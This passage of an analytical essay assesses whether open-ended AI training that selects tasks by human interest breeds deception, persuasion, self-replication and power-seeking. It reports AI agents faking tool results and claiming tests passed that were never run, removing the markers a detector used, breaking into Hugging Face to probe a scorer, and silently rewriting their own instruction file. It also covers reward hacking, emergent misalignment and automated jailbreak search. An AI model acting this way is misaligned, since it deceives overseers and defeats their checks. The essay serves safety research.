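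After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. The researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes faked its use of tools when its input became very long. In one case it wrote a report that six tests had passed when it had run none.

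Selection didn't cause the fake report, because the system never changed the language model, only the software around it. It is also doubtful that the report was deception in the sense adopted earlier, which requires output that conflicts with what the system represents as true. The model may just have continued the log the way such logs usually go.

Selection did play a part in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented the faking. Real tool use left special markers in the log. If the same markers appeared in the language model's plain text, the model was imitating a tool, and a detector hidden from the agents checked for this. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving the logs and removing fake results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had stopped logging the markers, despite an instruction to leave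 them alone, so the detector could no longer catch any faking.

The second agent hadn't solved the problem, but its score would have made it the top candidate to be the parent of further agents. It is unclear why the agent made the change. A comment in the new code describes it as a move to a structured format, so it may have been an honest attempt to tidy up. The agent would get the high score in either case. The researchers found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the detector's code.

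An interest filter chooses tasks but doesn't change how they are scored, so this kind of gaming could happen with or without one. But a filter could indirectly make it more common. OMNI-EPIC generates a success check for each new task, and unusual tasks may be harder to check correctly. If so, a filter that selects for surprising tasks would give the agent more faulty checks to exploit, even if none of the tasks involved deception.

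Absolute Zero, a self-play system, selects tasks mainly by difficulty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one language model write small programming puzzles and then solve them. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. A computer runs the program to check the answer. When the model writes a puzzle, it earns a reward that depends on s, its own average success rate in several attempts at solving it:

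reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one that it solves four times, and zero for one that it always or never solves. It is therefore highest for puzzles that the model can only just solve, although according to the paper it favours moderate difficulty.

One model trained this way, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, produced several passages that worried the researchers. While planning a deliberately confusing function, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

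The remark is weak evidence of a deceptive tendency, because the model had been asked for a hard puzzle to give a test subject, which is close to being asked to outsmart the solver. The researchers didn't measure how often such passages appeared, or whether the model also wrote them before training. The reward does favour making code more convoluted than the function requires, which resembles mild deception, and the model often did this in two of the three kinds of puzzle.

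Learnability wasn't the only influence on the puzzles. The prompt also called for puzzles that were difficult and different from the examples. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the model to write puzzles and relied on the prompt, the average score on mathematics and coding tests fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. The prompt and the model's earlier training on human text seem to have mostly determined which puzzles it wrote. The puzzles had no access to files or networks and involved nobody to deceive, so the experiment shows little about what a difficulty rule would select in a richer environment.

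### Interest defined without people

The definition of interest that applies to any learner, human or not, has a precise form called compression progress, which Jürgen Schmidhuber has long proposed. It measures how much something helps a learner shorten the description of all its data. The description has two parts, the learner's model and whatever information is needed to recover the data from the model. The total length is

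L = length of the model + length of the data given the model

and progress is the amount by which L falls. A learner might store 1,000 temperature readings at 10 bits each, for a total of 10,000 bits. If it discovers that they follow a daily cycle, it might need 500 bits for the rule and 3 bits per reading for what the rule doesn't explain. The total falls to 3,500 bits, a progress of 6,500. Television static yields no progress, because no rule makes it shorter, and neither does a cycle that the learner already knows.

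A learner choosing what to study next must estimate this progress before doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber examine when past progress predicts future progress. They prove, under certain assumptions about how data arise, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three simple kinds of computing system, one based on Brainfuck, agreed with the theory. A learner that followed this rule would therefore leave a subject soon after it stopped making discoveries there, however fascinating people found the subject.

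Compression progress and human interest can favour different tasks, because a topic that teaches a person a lot may teach a machine little. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that a language model imitating human judgement has no special information about what it could itself learn. A new kind of confidence trick might interest people but teach nothing to a model trained on thousands of accounts of fraud. Conversely, long lists of leaked passwords would bore most people, but they contain regularities that a machine could learn and that would help it break into accounts. Choosing tasks by compression progress would favour this kind of dull but dangerous material, which a filter for human interest would tend to reject.

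Whether compression progress favours deception or persuasion depends on the data. If a learner's data contain many conversations, a good model of what people believe and how they change their minds would considerably shorten the description of the data. Compression progress would then favour studying persuasion, whether or not anyone found it exciting. But predicting how people respond to an argument is only part of persuading them, and a learner with only weather records would make no compression progress by studying people.

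### Evidence from general-purpose models

Developers of the leading language models publish little about how they choose training tasks, and none is known to use an interest filter like OMNI's. Their models still have some of the four capabilities. But the models learned from human writing, and people write more about what interests them, so human interest could have shaped the models without any filter. The comparison can therefore show only whether a capability requires a filter in addition to that training.

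The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into four parts in *RepliBench* (2025): obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that define it), installing the model on new computers and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but it tested models from early 2025, and their successors are much better at long computer tasks. These skills are mostly ordinary system administration, so a model trained to be useful to programmers would acquire many of them anyway.

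The evidence is stronger for persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system evidently doesn't need a filter for human interest to become persuasive. Training on human conversation and on people's ratings of the model's answers may be enough.

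In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

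If METR is right that the agents sought access to learn something about their score, the incident fits the instrumental account of power better than the account based on interest. Omohundro's chess robot would similarly seek computing power to win games. The incident also resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers, because the scoring system became a target. But the agents were taking a hacking test, which made breaking into computers an obvious thing to try. One incident can't show how often agents would do the same during other work, and a motive inferred from what agents wrote and did is less certain than the record of what happened.

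### What an interest filter could add

A filter for human interest can make a capability appear sooner, even if the capability would also appear without it. Suppose an agent needs to practise 1,000 deceptive tasks before it can deceive people reliably. If 1 per cent of its training tasks are deceptive, it needs 100,000 tasks to learn the skill. A filter with a selection ratio of about 3 raises the share to 2.9 per cent, so the agent needs only about 34,500. In a training run of 50,000 tasks, the agent would acquire the skill only with the filter, but in a run of a million the filter would make little difference.

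A filter for human interest can't favour persuasion tasks if none are proposed. The model that writes the tasks may therefore matter more here than the filter, because a model trained on human text can introduce bluffing games and sales pitches into a system that would otherwise have practised only movement and construction. OMNI-EPIC, for example, prompts its generator for interesting tasks, so human interest could add dangerous tasks at that stage even if the later check favoured none of them.

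Choosing tasks by human interest could plausibly add most to a system's ability to persuade and deceive people. Both abilities need tasks that involve other minds, and rules based on difficulty, test scores or control over objects don't particularly favor such tasks. This applies mainly to agents that start with few social skills. A system built on a current language model is already persuasive, so the filter could at most strengthen its existing abilities.

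Choosing tasks by human interest has less effect on whether agents learn to acquire power, because resources and access are useful for so many tasks that an agent would practise getting them under almost any selection rule. It has even less effect on whether agents learn to game tests, which depends on how the system scores a task and how hard the agent tries to raise its score.

It is harder to tell whether self-replication depends on a filter for human interest. Where copies can persist and multiply, selection favours copying regardless of what people think of it, and a model trained to administer computers learns most of the necessary steps through useful work. An interest filter would matter in the remaining cases, such as when an agent has general computer skills but has never had a reason to combine them to copy itself. A task generator trained on a lot of science fiction might well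 propose self-replication as a task.

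## How a chosen task becomes a dangerous capability or tendency

When an interest filter gives an agent a thousand games of bluffing, that choice by itself changes only what the agent practises. The argument's fourth premise requires that the practice produce an ability that works outside the games. Training might also change what the agent tends to do unasked, which would supply the disposition that the argument leaves out. Recent experiments with language models bear on both possibilities. In many of them, the outcome depended on how the task was scored and worded as well as on its subject.

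### From bluffing in games to deceiving people

Some game-playing agents can't carry deception out of their game. *Solly*, an agent discussed in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker at the level of elite human players and bluffs more than they do in some situations. But it produces only bids and challenges, so it can't mislead anyone about anything outside the game. A language model produces text both inside and outside a game, so deception it learns in the game could carry over to other settings.

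In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far such skills carry over. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on three games in which some players have secret roles and the rest try to expose them. In Werewolves, for instance, two players secretly kill villagers at night, and by day all the players debate whom to execute. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played about 52,000 games against Google's larger Gemma-3-27B, with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether its side won.

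The model's win rate on the three training games rose from 57 per cent after imitation to 81 per cent. On three similar games it had never played, its win rate rose from 40 to 54 per cent, so about 60 per cent of the gain carried over. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues reported results from the point in training when the model did best on the new games. A second run of the same recipe gained as much on the training games but finished at 38 per cent on the new ones, slightly below where it started. In ten runs of a lighter recipe, about a third of the gain carried over on average.

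These win rates combine deceiving and detecting, because the model played both sides. When it played for the majority, which has to find the hidden players, reward training raised its win rate over all six games from 44 to 61 per cent against Gemma and from 41 to 57 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it never met in training. When it played the hidden side, which has to deceive, its win rate rose from 52 to 74 per cent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen, so it seems to have learned how to deceive Gemma in particular. Imitation training had done more for deception in general, raising the hidden side's win rate against Qwen from 27 to 37.5 per cent. In a wider tournament of 17 games, reward training produced no significant improvement in the bluffing games.

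These results seem to count against the premise, but an open-ended system would train differently. He and colleagues trained a model on three games against one opponent, and it overfitted when they trained it for longer. Playing as the spies in Resistance, one of the unfamiliar games, it won 27 of 60 games, down from 52. They suggest that a model may need a diverse pool of opponents to learn deceptive strategies that transfer. A system that drops mastered tasks and rejects repeats might well provide such a pool, so results from narrow training may understate the risk.

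Bargaining skills may transfer more easily. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that progressed from naive haggling to sophisticated persuasion and then did well against stronger negotiators it hadn't trained with. Agents can also become less honest as they get better at bargaining. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle by text over goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a highest acceptable price, the seller has a lowest one, and the gap between them is the surplus they can share. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to capture as much of the surplus as possible, using a reward with no term for lying.

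When the trained agent was better informed than the other side, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Another language model, which saw both secret prices, rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). The rating fell by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. However, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training mainly changed the offers, which sometimes went past the other side's limit while the accompanying messages stayed bland. The agents may have learned to bargain harder more than to deceive, and the researchers did not test them outside bargaining.

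There is better evidence that training can make a model more persuasive to real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models. Further training and similar methods, applied after initial training, made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. Some of this training aimed directly at persuasion, so the result doesn't show that a game would have the same effect. It does make a persuasion task more worrying if the system measures success by whether people change their minds.

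### The reward matters as well as the task

Choosing a game of deception doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to deceive. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models only for winning and got unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. A win depends on many statements and votes by several players, so it's hard to tell which statement helped. A reward for winning worked better for He and colleagues, but their model had already been trained to imitate winners.

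Training worked more reliably when Zhang, Zhai and colleagues rewarded influence itself. In a task based on the game Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained agent, and voted again. The reward depended on whether the second vote went in the agent's favour and on how many votes had changed. All five models tested improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 per cent. Human judges also rated the behaviour of models trained on a combination of such rewards as more persuasive, although the players whose votes had changed were language models.

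If lying rarely helps an agent win, a reward for winning will seldom reinforce it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. The impostors mostly equivocated rather than lied, and their deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

Conversely, a task that nobody would label deceptive can reward deceit. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful. Most attempts to estimate a selection ratio would count "Write an advert for a kettle" as an ordinary task, so counting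 tasks by their descriptions can miss much of the training in deception.

### How a narrow habit can spread

A model may also pick up a general tendency from a narrow task. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment behind the term. Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

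*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers on unrelated tasks about 20 per cent of the time, up from zero. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The second group had learned to produce much the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain why the misalignment spread to unrelated tasks.

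Dishonesty can spread in the same way. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models trained on misaligned examples became more likely to lie under pressure, and that mixing 1 per cent of such examples into ordinary training data was enough to produce dishonest behaviour. If dangerous tasks had the same effect, making up 1 per cent of a system's training would be enough to make it dishonest, even without an interest filter. But a game of poker differs from an example of harmful advice, as the effect of the educational framing suggests.

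Reward hacking means gaming the score instead of doing the task, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. It may matter more for open-ended systems. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) linked reward hacking to broader misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in later experiments. Measures of misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

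The same experiments tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also trained a model on artificial documents which said that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but the misalignment still spread, so the timing or form of the permission seems to matter.

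One explanation, which *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* attributes to Su and colleagues, is that a language model has something like a character, which training adjusts. Training it to slip security holes into customers' programs would then shift it toward the character of someone careless or malicious, while training it to write the same holes for a lesson would not, because a teacher would do that.

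Framing may also hide a problem without solving it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could pass ordinary safety tests and misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training. If a model learned to deceive in games, the trigger might be anything that looks like a contest, such as a negotiation or an election campaign.

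### Deception learned openly as a game

Everyone playing Werewolf knows that the rules allow lying. If the findings on framing carry over, an agent that learns deception in such a game should be less likely to become dishonest in general than one that learns it by misleading a user. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, similarly compares the model's lies to bluffing in poker.

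He and colleagues tested their model outside the games with AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. The table shows how the model behaved in 290 conversations at each stage of training.

| Training so far | Truthful | Concealed or equivocated | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
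| Imitation of winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 rounds of reward training | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 rounds of reward training | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outside the games, the model told fewer outright falsehoods at each stage, and the small changes in truthful answers during reward training could be due to chance. But its style of deception carried over. In the games, it had learned to accuse players it knew to be innocent, which the others couldn't disprove, and to avoid false statements that they could check. Outside the games, it similarly moved from falsehoods to evasion. An overseer would find evasion harder to catch, so the change isn't clearly an improvement. The test also doesn't measure whether the model became better at fooling anyone.

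Honesty can also carry over to new tasks. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduces a game in which leading models behaved deceptively 73 per cent of the time on average, without being told to deceive. Two methods of making models more honest, both developed on questions about the models themselves, also worked in this game. One method adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, and stronger adjustments to Qwen3.6-27B produced steadily less deception.

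However strong the protection from a game's rules is, it covers only tasks that have such rules. A task generator could just as easily write "convince the customer to renew" without specifying whether lying is allowed. The protection also doesn't cover reward hacking. An agent that exploits a gap in the code that scores its bridge-building is cheating the system that trains it, which the task doesn't permit. On present evidence, a faulty check on a harmless task could damage an agent's character more than many fair games of poker. The argument about human interest applies to this danger only if interesting tasks are also harder to score correctly.

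### Safety drift in agents that change themselves

Self-evolving agents update themselves from experience by revising their instructions, memory, tools or weights. They resemble open-ended systems in that nobody fixes in advance what they will become. *SEABench* (2026) defines the safety of such an agent, A, over a range of tasks, Q, as

J(A; Q) = E[ψ(y, c)]

where c is the safety constraint on a task, y is what the agent does, and ψ is 1 if the behaviour satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over tasks and behaviour. If an agent respects the constraint in 95 of 100 cases at first and in 88 after several updates, J falls from 0.95 to 0.88. The definition needs no attacker. An agent can drift because it optimises for success at its tasks or generalises too broadly from a user's feedback.

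*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on their own data became less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Even a step that combines several answers could make an agent's output less safe. These findings also weaken the link between dangerous tasks and dangerous agents, because an agent could become less safe while doing ordinary tasks. The remedies were fairly simple and included a short round of safety training after the self-training and a safety reminder in the step that combined the answers.

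Competition can make an agent drift toward deception. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, such as a technology project. Each bidder knew its own weaknesses, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After a session, a bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. With no guidance about honesty, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 8 to 44 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

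Ying and colleagues also tested strategies from one scenario in nine new ones. Instructions that the agents had developed under encouragement to deceive won every time for two of the models, while Qwen's honest instructions won 67 per cent of the time. They conclude that deception is a transferable skill and an evolutionarily stable strategy. But each agent revised its instructions only once, which isn't enough to show that the strategy is stable. Most agents were also deceptive from the start, making at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of initial sessions when the prompt didn't mention deception. The new scenarios were still bids for contracts, so they don't show transfer to other kinds of deception.

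Drift can also occur when agents mostly talk to one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that refused dangerous requests at first but went along with them as the conversation grew longer, calling it "academic exploration". The paper's explanation, that isolated systems inevitably move toward disorder, is much more speculative than the conversations it reports. Sheth and colleagues cite a more concrete case from OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own computers. One copy reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and no one noticed for two weeks. None of these systems chose its tasks by human interest, but an interest-guided agent that could edit itself would face the same problem.

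### Stepping stones

The tasks discussed so far resemble the abilities they might produce. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that when an ambitious discovery is many steps away, the intermediate results that lead to it rarely resemble it. Someone who keeps only results that resemble the goal will therefore tend to throw away the ones that lead there.

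Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users picked the images they liked from a small set, and the program produced slightly altered offspring. They could also continue from pictures others had bred. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the site set no objective and encouraged people to follow whatever they found interesting. Human interest was in effect the filter that determined which pictures were bred further.

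*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Stanley was breeding variations of an image that looked like an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. After a few more selections, he had a picture of a car. Nobody looking for a car would have started with the face. The surprise led him to come up with novelty search, an algorithm that has no goal and selects whatever differs most from what came before.

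Later experiments tested the idea with other pictures, since the car alone could have been a fluke. Picbreeder users had bred a skull in 74 generations and a butterfly in 90. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that Woolley and Stanley gave the same algorithm these images as explicit targets, and it failed to find them again. This is good evidence that aiming directly at a picture can fail. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens with skills, which have more structure than pictures and often build on one another in a predictable order, as Crafter's tools do.

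Where the claim holds for skills, a reviewer can't make an open-ended system safe by inspecting its tasks one at a time. Suppose an agent learns to rent a server, back up its files and restart a program after a crash. Each task is useful and dull, but together they cover much of what a program needs to copy itself. A reviewer could read 100 such task descriptions in an afternoon, but couldn't check all 161,700 possible groups of three in that time. Some dangerous combinations would also involve skills the agent hasn't learned yet.

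Sheth and colleagues express a related problem formally. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time t expects from an artifact A, and let ε be the most harm anyone is willing to accept. Certification fails when

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t\*) > ε, for some t < t′ < t\*

The condition is that an earlier artifact passes the safety check and a later one would not. An open-ended system has to keep producing novel artifacts, so the early ones are a poor sample of the later ones. The condition shows that a harmful artifact can't be ruled out just because all the earlier ones passed, but it doesn't show that one will appear.

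Dangerous-looking tasks can also be stepping stones to useful abilities. *SPIRAL* (2025) improved language models' mathematical reasoning by training them to play games against themselves, in some cases only Kuhn Poker, a tiny card game that rewards bluffing. The models worked through problems case by case about as often in mathematics as in the games (71 and 72 per cent), but calculated expected values much less often in mathematics (28 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the games).

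Deception games can also train models to detect deception. In the unfamiliar games that He and colleagues used, the share of the majority's votes cast against a hidden player rose from 47 to 64 per cent after reward training. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to work out from Avalon transcripts who was on which team, and its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. A developer who banned every game that involves lying would lose a promising way to train lie detectors.

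Stepping stones are unpredictable, which also weakens the argument about human interest. If tasks seldom resemble what they eventually lead to, the selection ratio is a poor guide to an agent's abilities after thousands of further tasks. It is more informative for closely related tasks, such as Werewolves and another game with hidden roles, between which He and colleagues found some transfer. A system that runs long enough could reach the same dangerous ability from bluffing games, server maintenance, or a task that nobody thought to list.

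## Replies from researchers who see open-endedness as a path to superhuman AI

Several researchers who build open-ended systems have written about the dangers and decided to continue. They were answering general worries about open-ended or self-improving AI, and none appears to have addressed the full argument about human interest. Their reasons are still relevant to it, because a moderate bias toward dangerous tasks might be worth accepting if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, or if open-ended search makes AI safer on balance.

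### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define an artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that people build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too. In their view, foundation models are not open-ended, because they learn from fixed datasets, and an observer who could predict the whole dataset would find nothing new in their output. Larger datasets probably won't help, because developers may soon run out of good text and images, and people seldom keep a full record of how they arrive at their discoveries. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the fastest route to superhuman intelligence is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms, so that a system forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from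 the results.

The argument is weak where it moves from the claim that superhuman AI will be open-ended to the claim that developers should build it through an open-ended process. A finished system can have a property that the process behind it lacked. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes AI-generating algorithms, which would automatically design an AI's architecture, learning method and training environments. Such an algorithm could aim at a fixed target, such as passing the Turing test, and stop once it reached it. The search would not be open-ended, although the AI it produced might be. Hughes and colleagues accept this distinction. They also concede that someone could in principle assemble a dataset that yields superhuman AI, and claim only that nobody could collect it efficiently in advance. Their argument therefore supports the open-ended route as the faster one, but gives no reason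 to think it is safer.

The AI system also needn't supply all the open-endedness itself. Hughes and colleagues picture the growth of knowledge as a joint process in which people and AI systems build on each other's results, and such a process could continue indefinitely with people choosing the tasks. AI companies already work partly in this way. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. This arrangement may be slower than one in which the system sets its own tasks, but it doesn't need a model of interestingness to choose them.

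Hughes and colleagues agree with defenders of the argument about human interest on one of its premises, that foundation models capture what people find interesting, and they cite OMNI in support.

### Keeping people able to follow

A superhuman system's output might remain novel and learnable to the system itself long after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues therefore insist that human observers come first where safety is concerned. They imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. Each article helps with the next until the reader's memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can't follow the article on the chain rule, so the series is no longer open-ended for that reader, however many articles remain. The same can happen in the board game Go. Experts have improved by studying the moves of DeepMind's Go programs, but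 average players reach a point where the play is too strange to teach them anything. A system that nobody can understand is therefore neither safe nor open-ended for people, which gives developers a practical reason to keep it understandable.

The reply is right that oversight requires understanding, but a learnable output can still be dangerous. A clear manual for making a nerve agent would be novel to most readers and learnable by many, and its clarity would make it more dangerous. A deceptive system could also go unnoticed, because the observer learns to predict only the output it sees. If the system always behaved well under observation, it would be easy to predict, and the observer would learn nothing about how it behaved elsewhere. The observer also chooses which features to predict, so someone who tracks how often an agent wins negotiations could keep getting better at forecasting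 its record without checking whether it lies.

Learnability also doesn't guarantee that anyone will have time to study the artifacts. If a system produces 100 artifacts a day and its overseers can study 20, they have a backlog of 2,400 after 30 days, even if they could have understood every artifact. Tim Rocktäschel, who wrote the paper with Hughes, later co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. A company that speeds up discovery brings that point closer unless it also speeds up human understanding.

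The demand for human observers gives defenders of interest filters a good argument, although Hughes and colleagues don't make it in this form. People will look at tasks they find interesting. A system that chose its tasks by compression progress might fill its archive with obscure regularities that no one inspects, so removing the filter could mean fewer dangerous tasks but worse oversight. In the earlier invented example, the filter raised the dangerous share of tasks from 1 to 2.9 per cent. Suppose that without the filter reviewers catch only a tenth of the dangerous tasks, so that 0.9 per cent of all tasks are dangerous and get through. With the filter, they would have to catch about 69 per cent of the dangerous tasks to do equally well. Human interest might raise the catch rate that much, but nobody has measured it.

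### Safe artifacts and useful artifacts

Open-ended systems can be unproductive as well as harmful. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all behaviour on a computer, a system may spend its time on obscure theorems, useless proteins or a few computer applications. Nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system toward an objective effectively without ending its open-endedness. They treat usefulness and safety as one research problem, since a mechanism that steered the system toward useful artifacts could also steer it toward safe ones. If they are right, developers will do much of the safety work for commercial reasons.

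Steering a system toward useful artifacts conflicts with steering it away from dangerous ones when an artifact is both, as persuasive skill often is. The two aims also allow very different error rates. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A developer can accept hundreds of thousands of useless programs to get one good one. A steering mechanism that works well enough for that could be far too weak to keep out dangerous artifacts, since even one might do serious damage.

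Hughes and colleagues call solutions to the safety problems "minimum specifications" and write that people should not be striving to build a powerful open-ended system without them. The problems include understanding what the system creates, guiding it, preparing society for the results, and preventing parts that are safe alone from interacting badly. They suggest research on each problem but give no test for deciding when it is solved.

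Their standard of a minimum specification, which has to hold before the system runs, is also in tension with another proposal in the same paper. They think some failures may be impossible to foresee, and want the combined system of people and AI to be "anti-fragile", so that it adapts after failures and gets stronger. This works for failures that people notice and can reverse, such as a fixation on useless proteins. But deception makes failures harder to notice and self-replication makes them harder to reverse, so both capabilities would undermine that process.

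### Searching for dangers before attackers do

Open-ended search can also serve as a safety tool. The best-known example is *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method for finding adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to make a language model break its safety training. "Red teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the method stores prompts in a grid whose dimensions are features such as category of harm and style of attack. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a target combination of features. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that combination, and the program keeps the new version if it works better than any prompt already stored for that combination.

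The grid keeps the search from refining only one kind of attack. Each run produced hundreds of adversarial prompts, with a success rate above 90 per cent on every model tested, including safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Variety also helps when fixing models, because a model trained on only one kind of attack may stay vulnerable to others. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later extended the search by letting the archive hold more prompts, and for one model it found more than 10,000 distinct prompts, compared with 100 from the older method.

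In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an undated essay written after he co-founded Recursive, Clune lists Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery among the methods that make AI development safer, because developers can correct the failures these methods find. This reply has the most direct experimental support of any, since automated search found real weaknesses in models whose developers had tried to remove them. But attackers can run the same kind of search. Defenders gain an advantage only if they start earlier, for instance through access to a model before its release, and if their repairs also work on attacks they haven't yet found.

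A search that stops finding anything new may still have missed something. Hughes and colleagues point out that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of it and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. AlphaZero had become superhuman without discovering them. In Rainbow Teaming, people also choose the features of the grid, so a kind of harm that nobody thought to include may go unexamined.

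Success at red teaming doesn't carry over to systems like OMNI. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that work against a fixed target model, and developers can restrict access to the resulting list. In OMNI, the agent trains on the selected tasks, so any dangerous result is an ability of the agent itself. If anything, Rainbow Teaming supports the worry about selection, because it shows how efficiently an open-ended search finds harmful things once its selection rule favours them.

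### Clune's case for going ahead

In *AI-GAs*, Clune, who worked on OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, calls research on AI-generating algorithms "more dangerous" than building AI piece by piece. He warns that the right ingredients might come together unexpectedly, so a scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find that it had created a powerful intelligence. Researchers would have less control over that intelligence's values and understand less about how it works, although he adds that hand-built systems might end up just as opaque.

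His remarks on deception place the danger in competition rather than in human interest. He warns that researchers might imitate the ruthless competition of natural evolution, perhaps without realising what their incentives reward, and that the resulting AI could be violent, jealous or deceptive because those traits helped it survive. In the same essay he describes a major open question that OMNI later took up, which is how to generate only environments that people find interesting. One could therefore defend OMNI as a less dangerous replacement for such competition. The bidding experiments, in which competition made language models more deceptive, lend this some support. But the realistic alternative to OMNI's filter was choosing tasks by learning progress alone, which doesn't require agents to compete. A filter that rates poker and Werewolf as interesting would also bring competition back.

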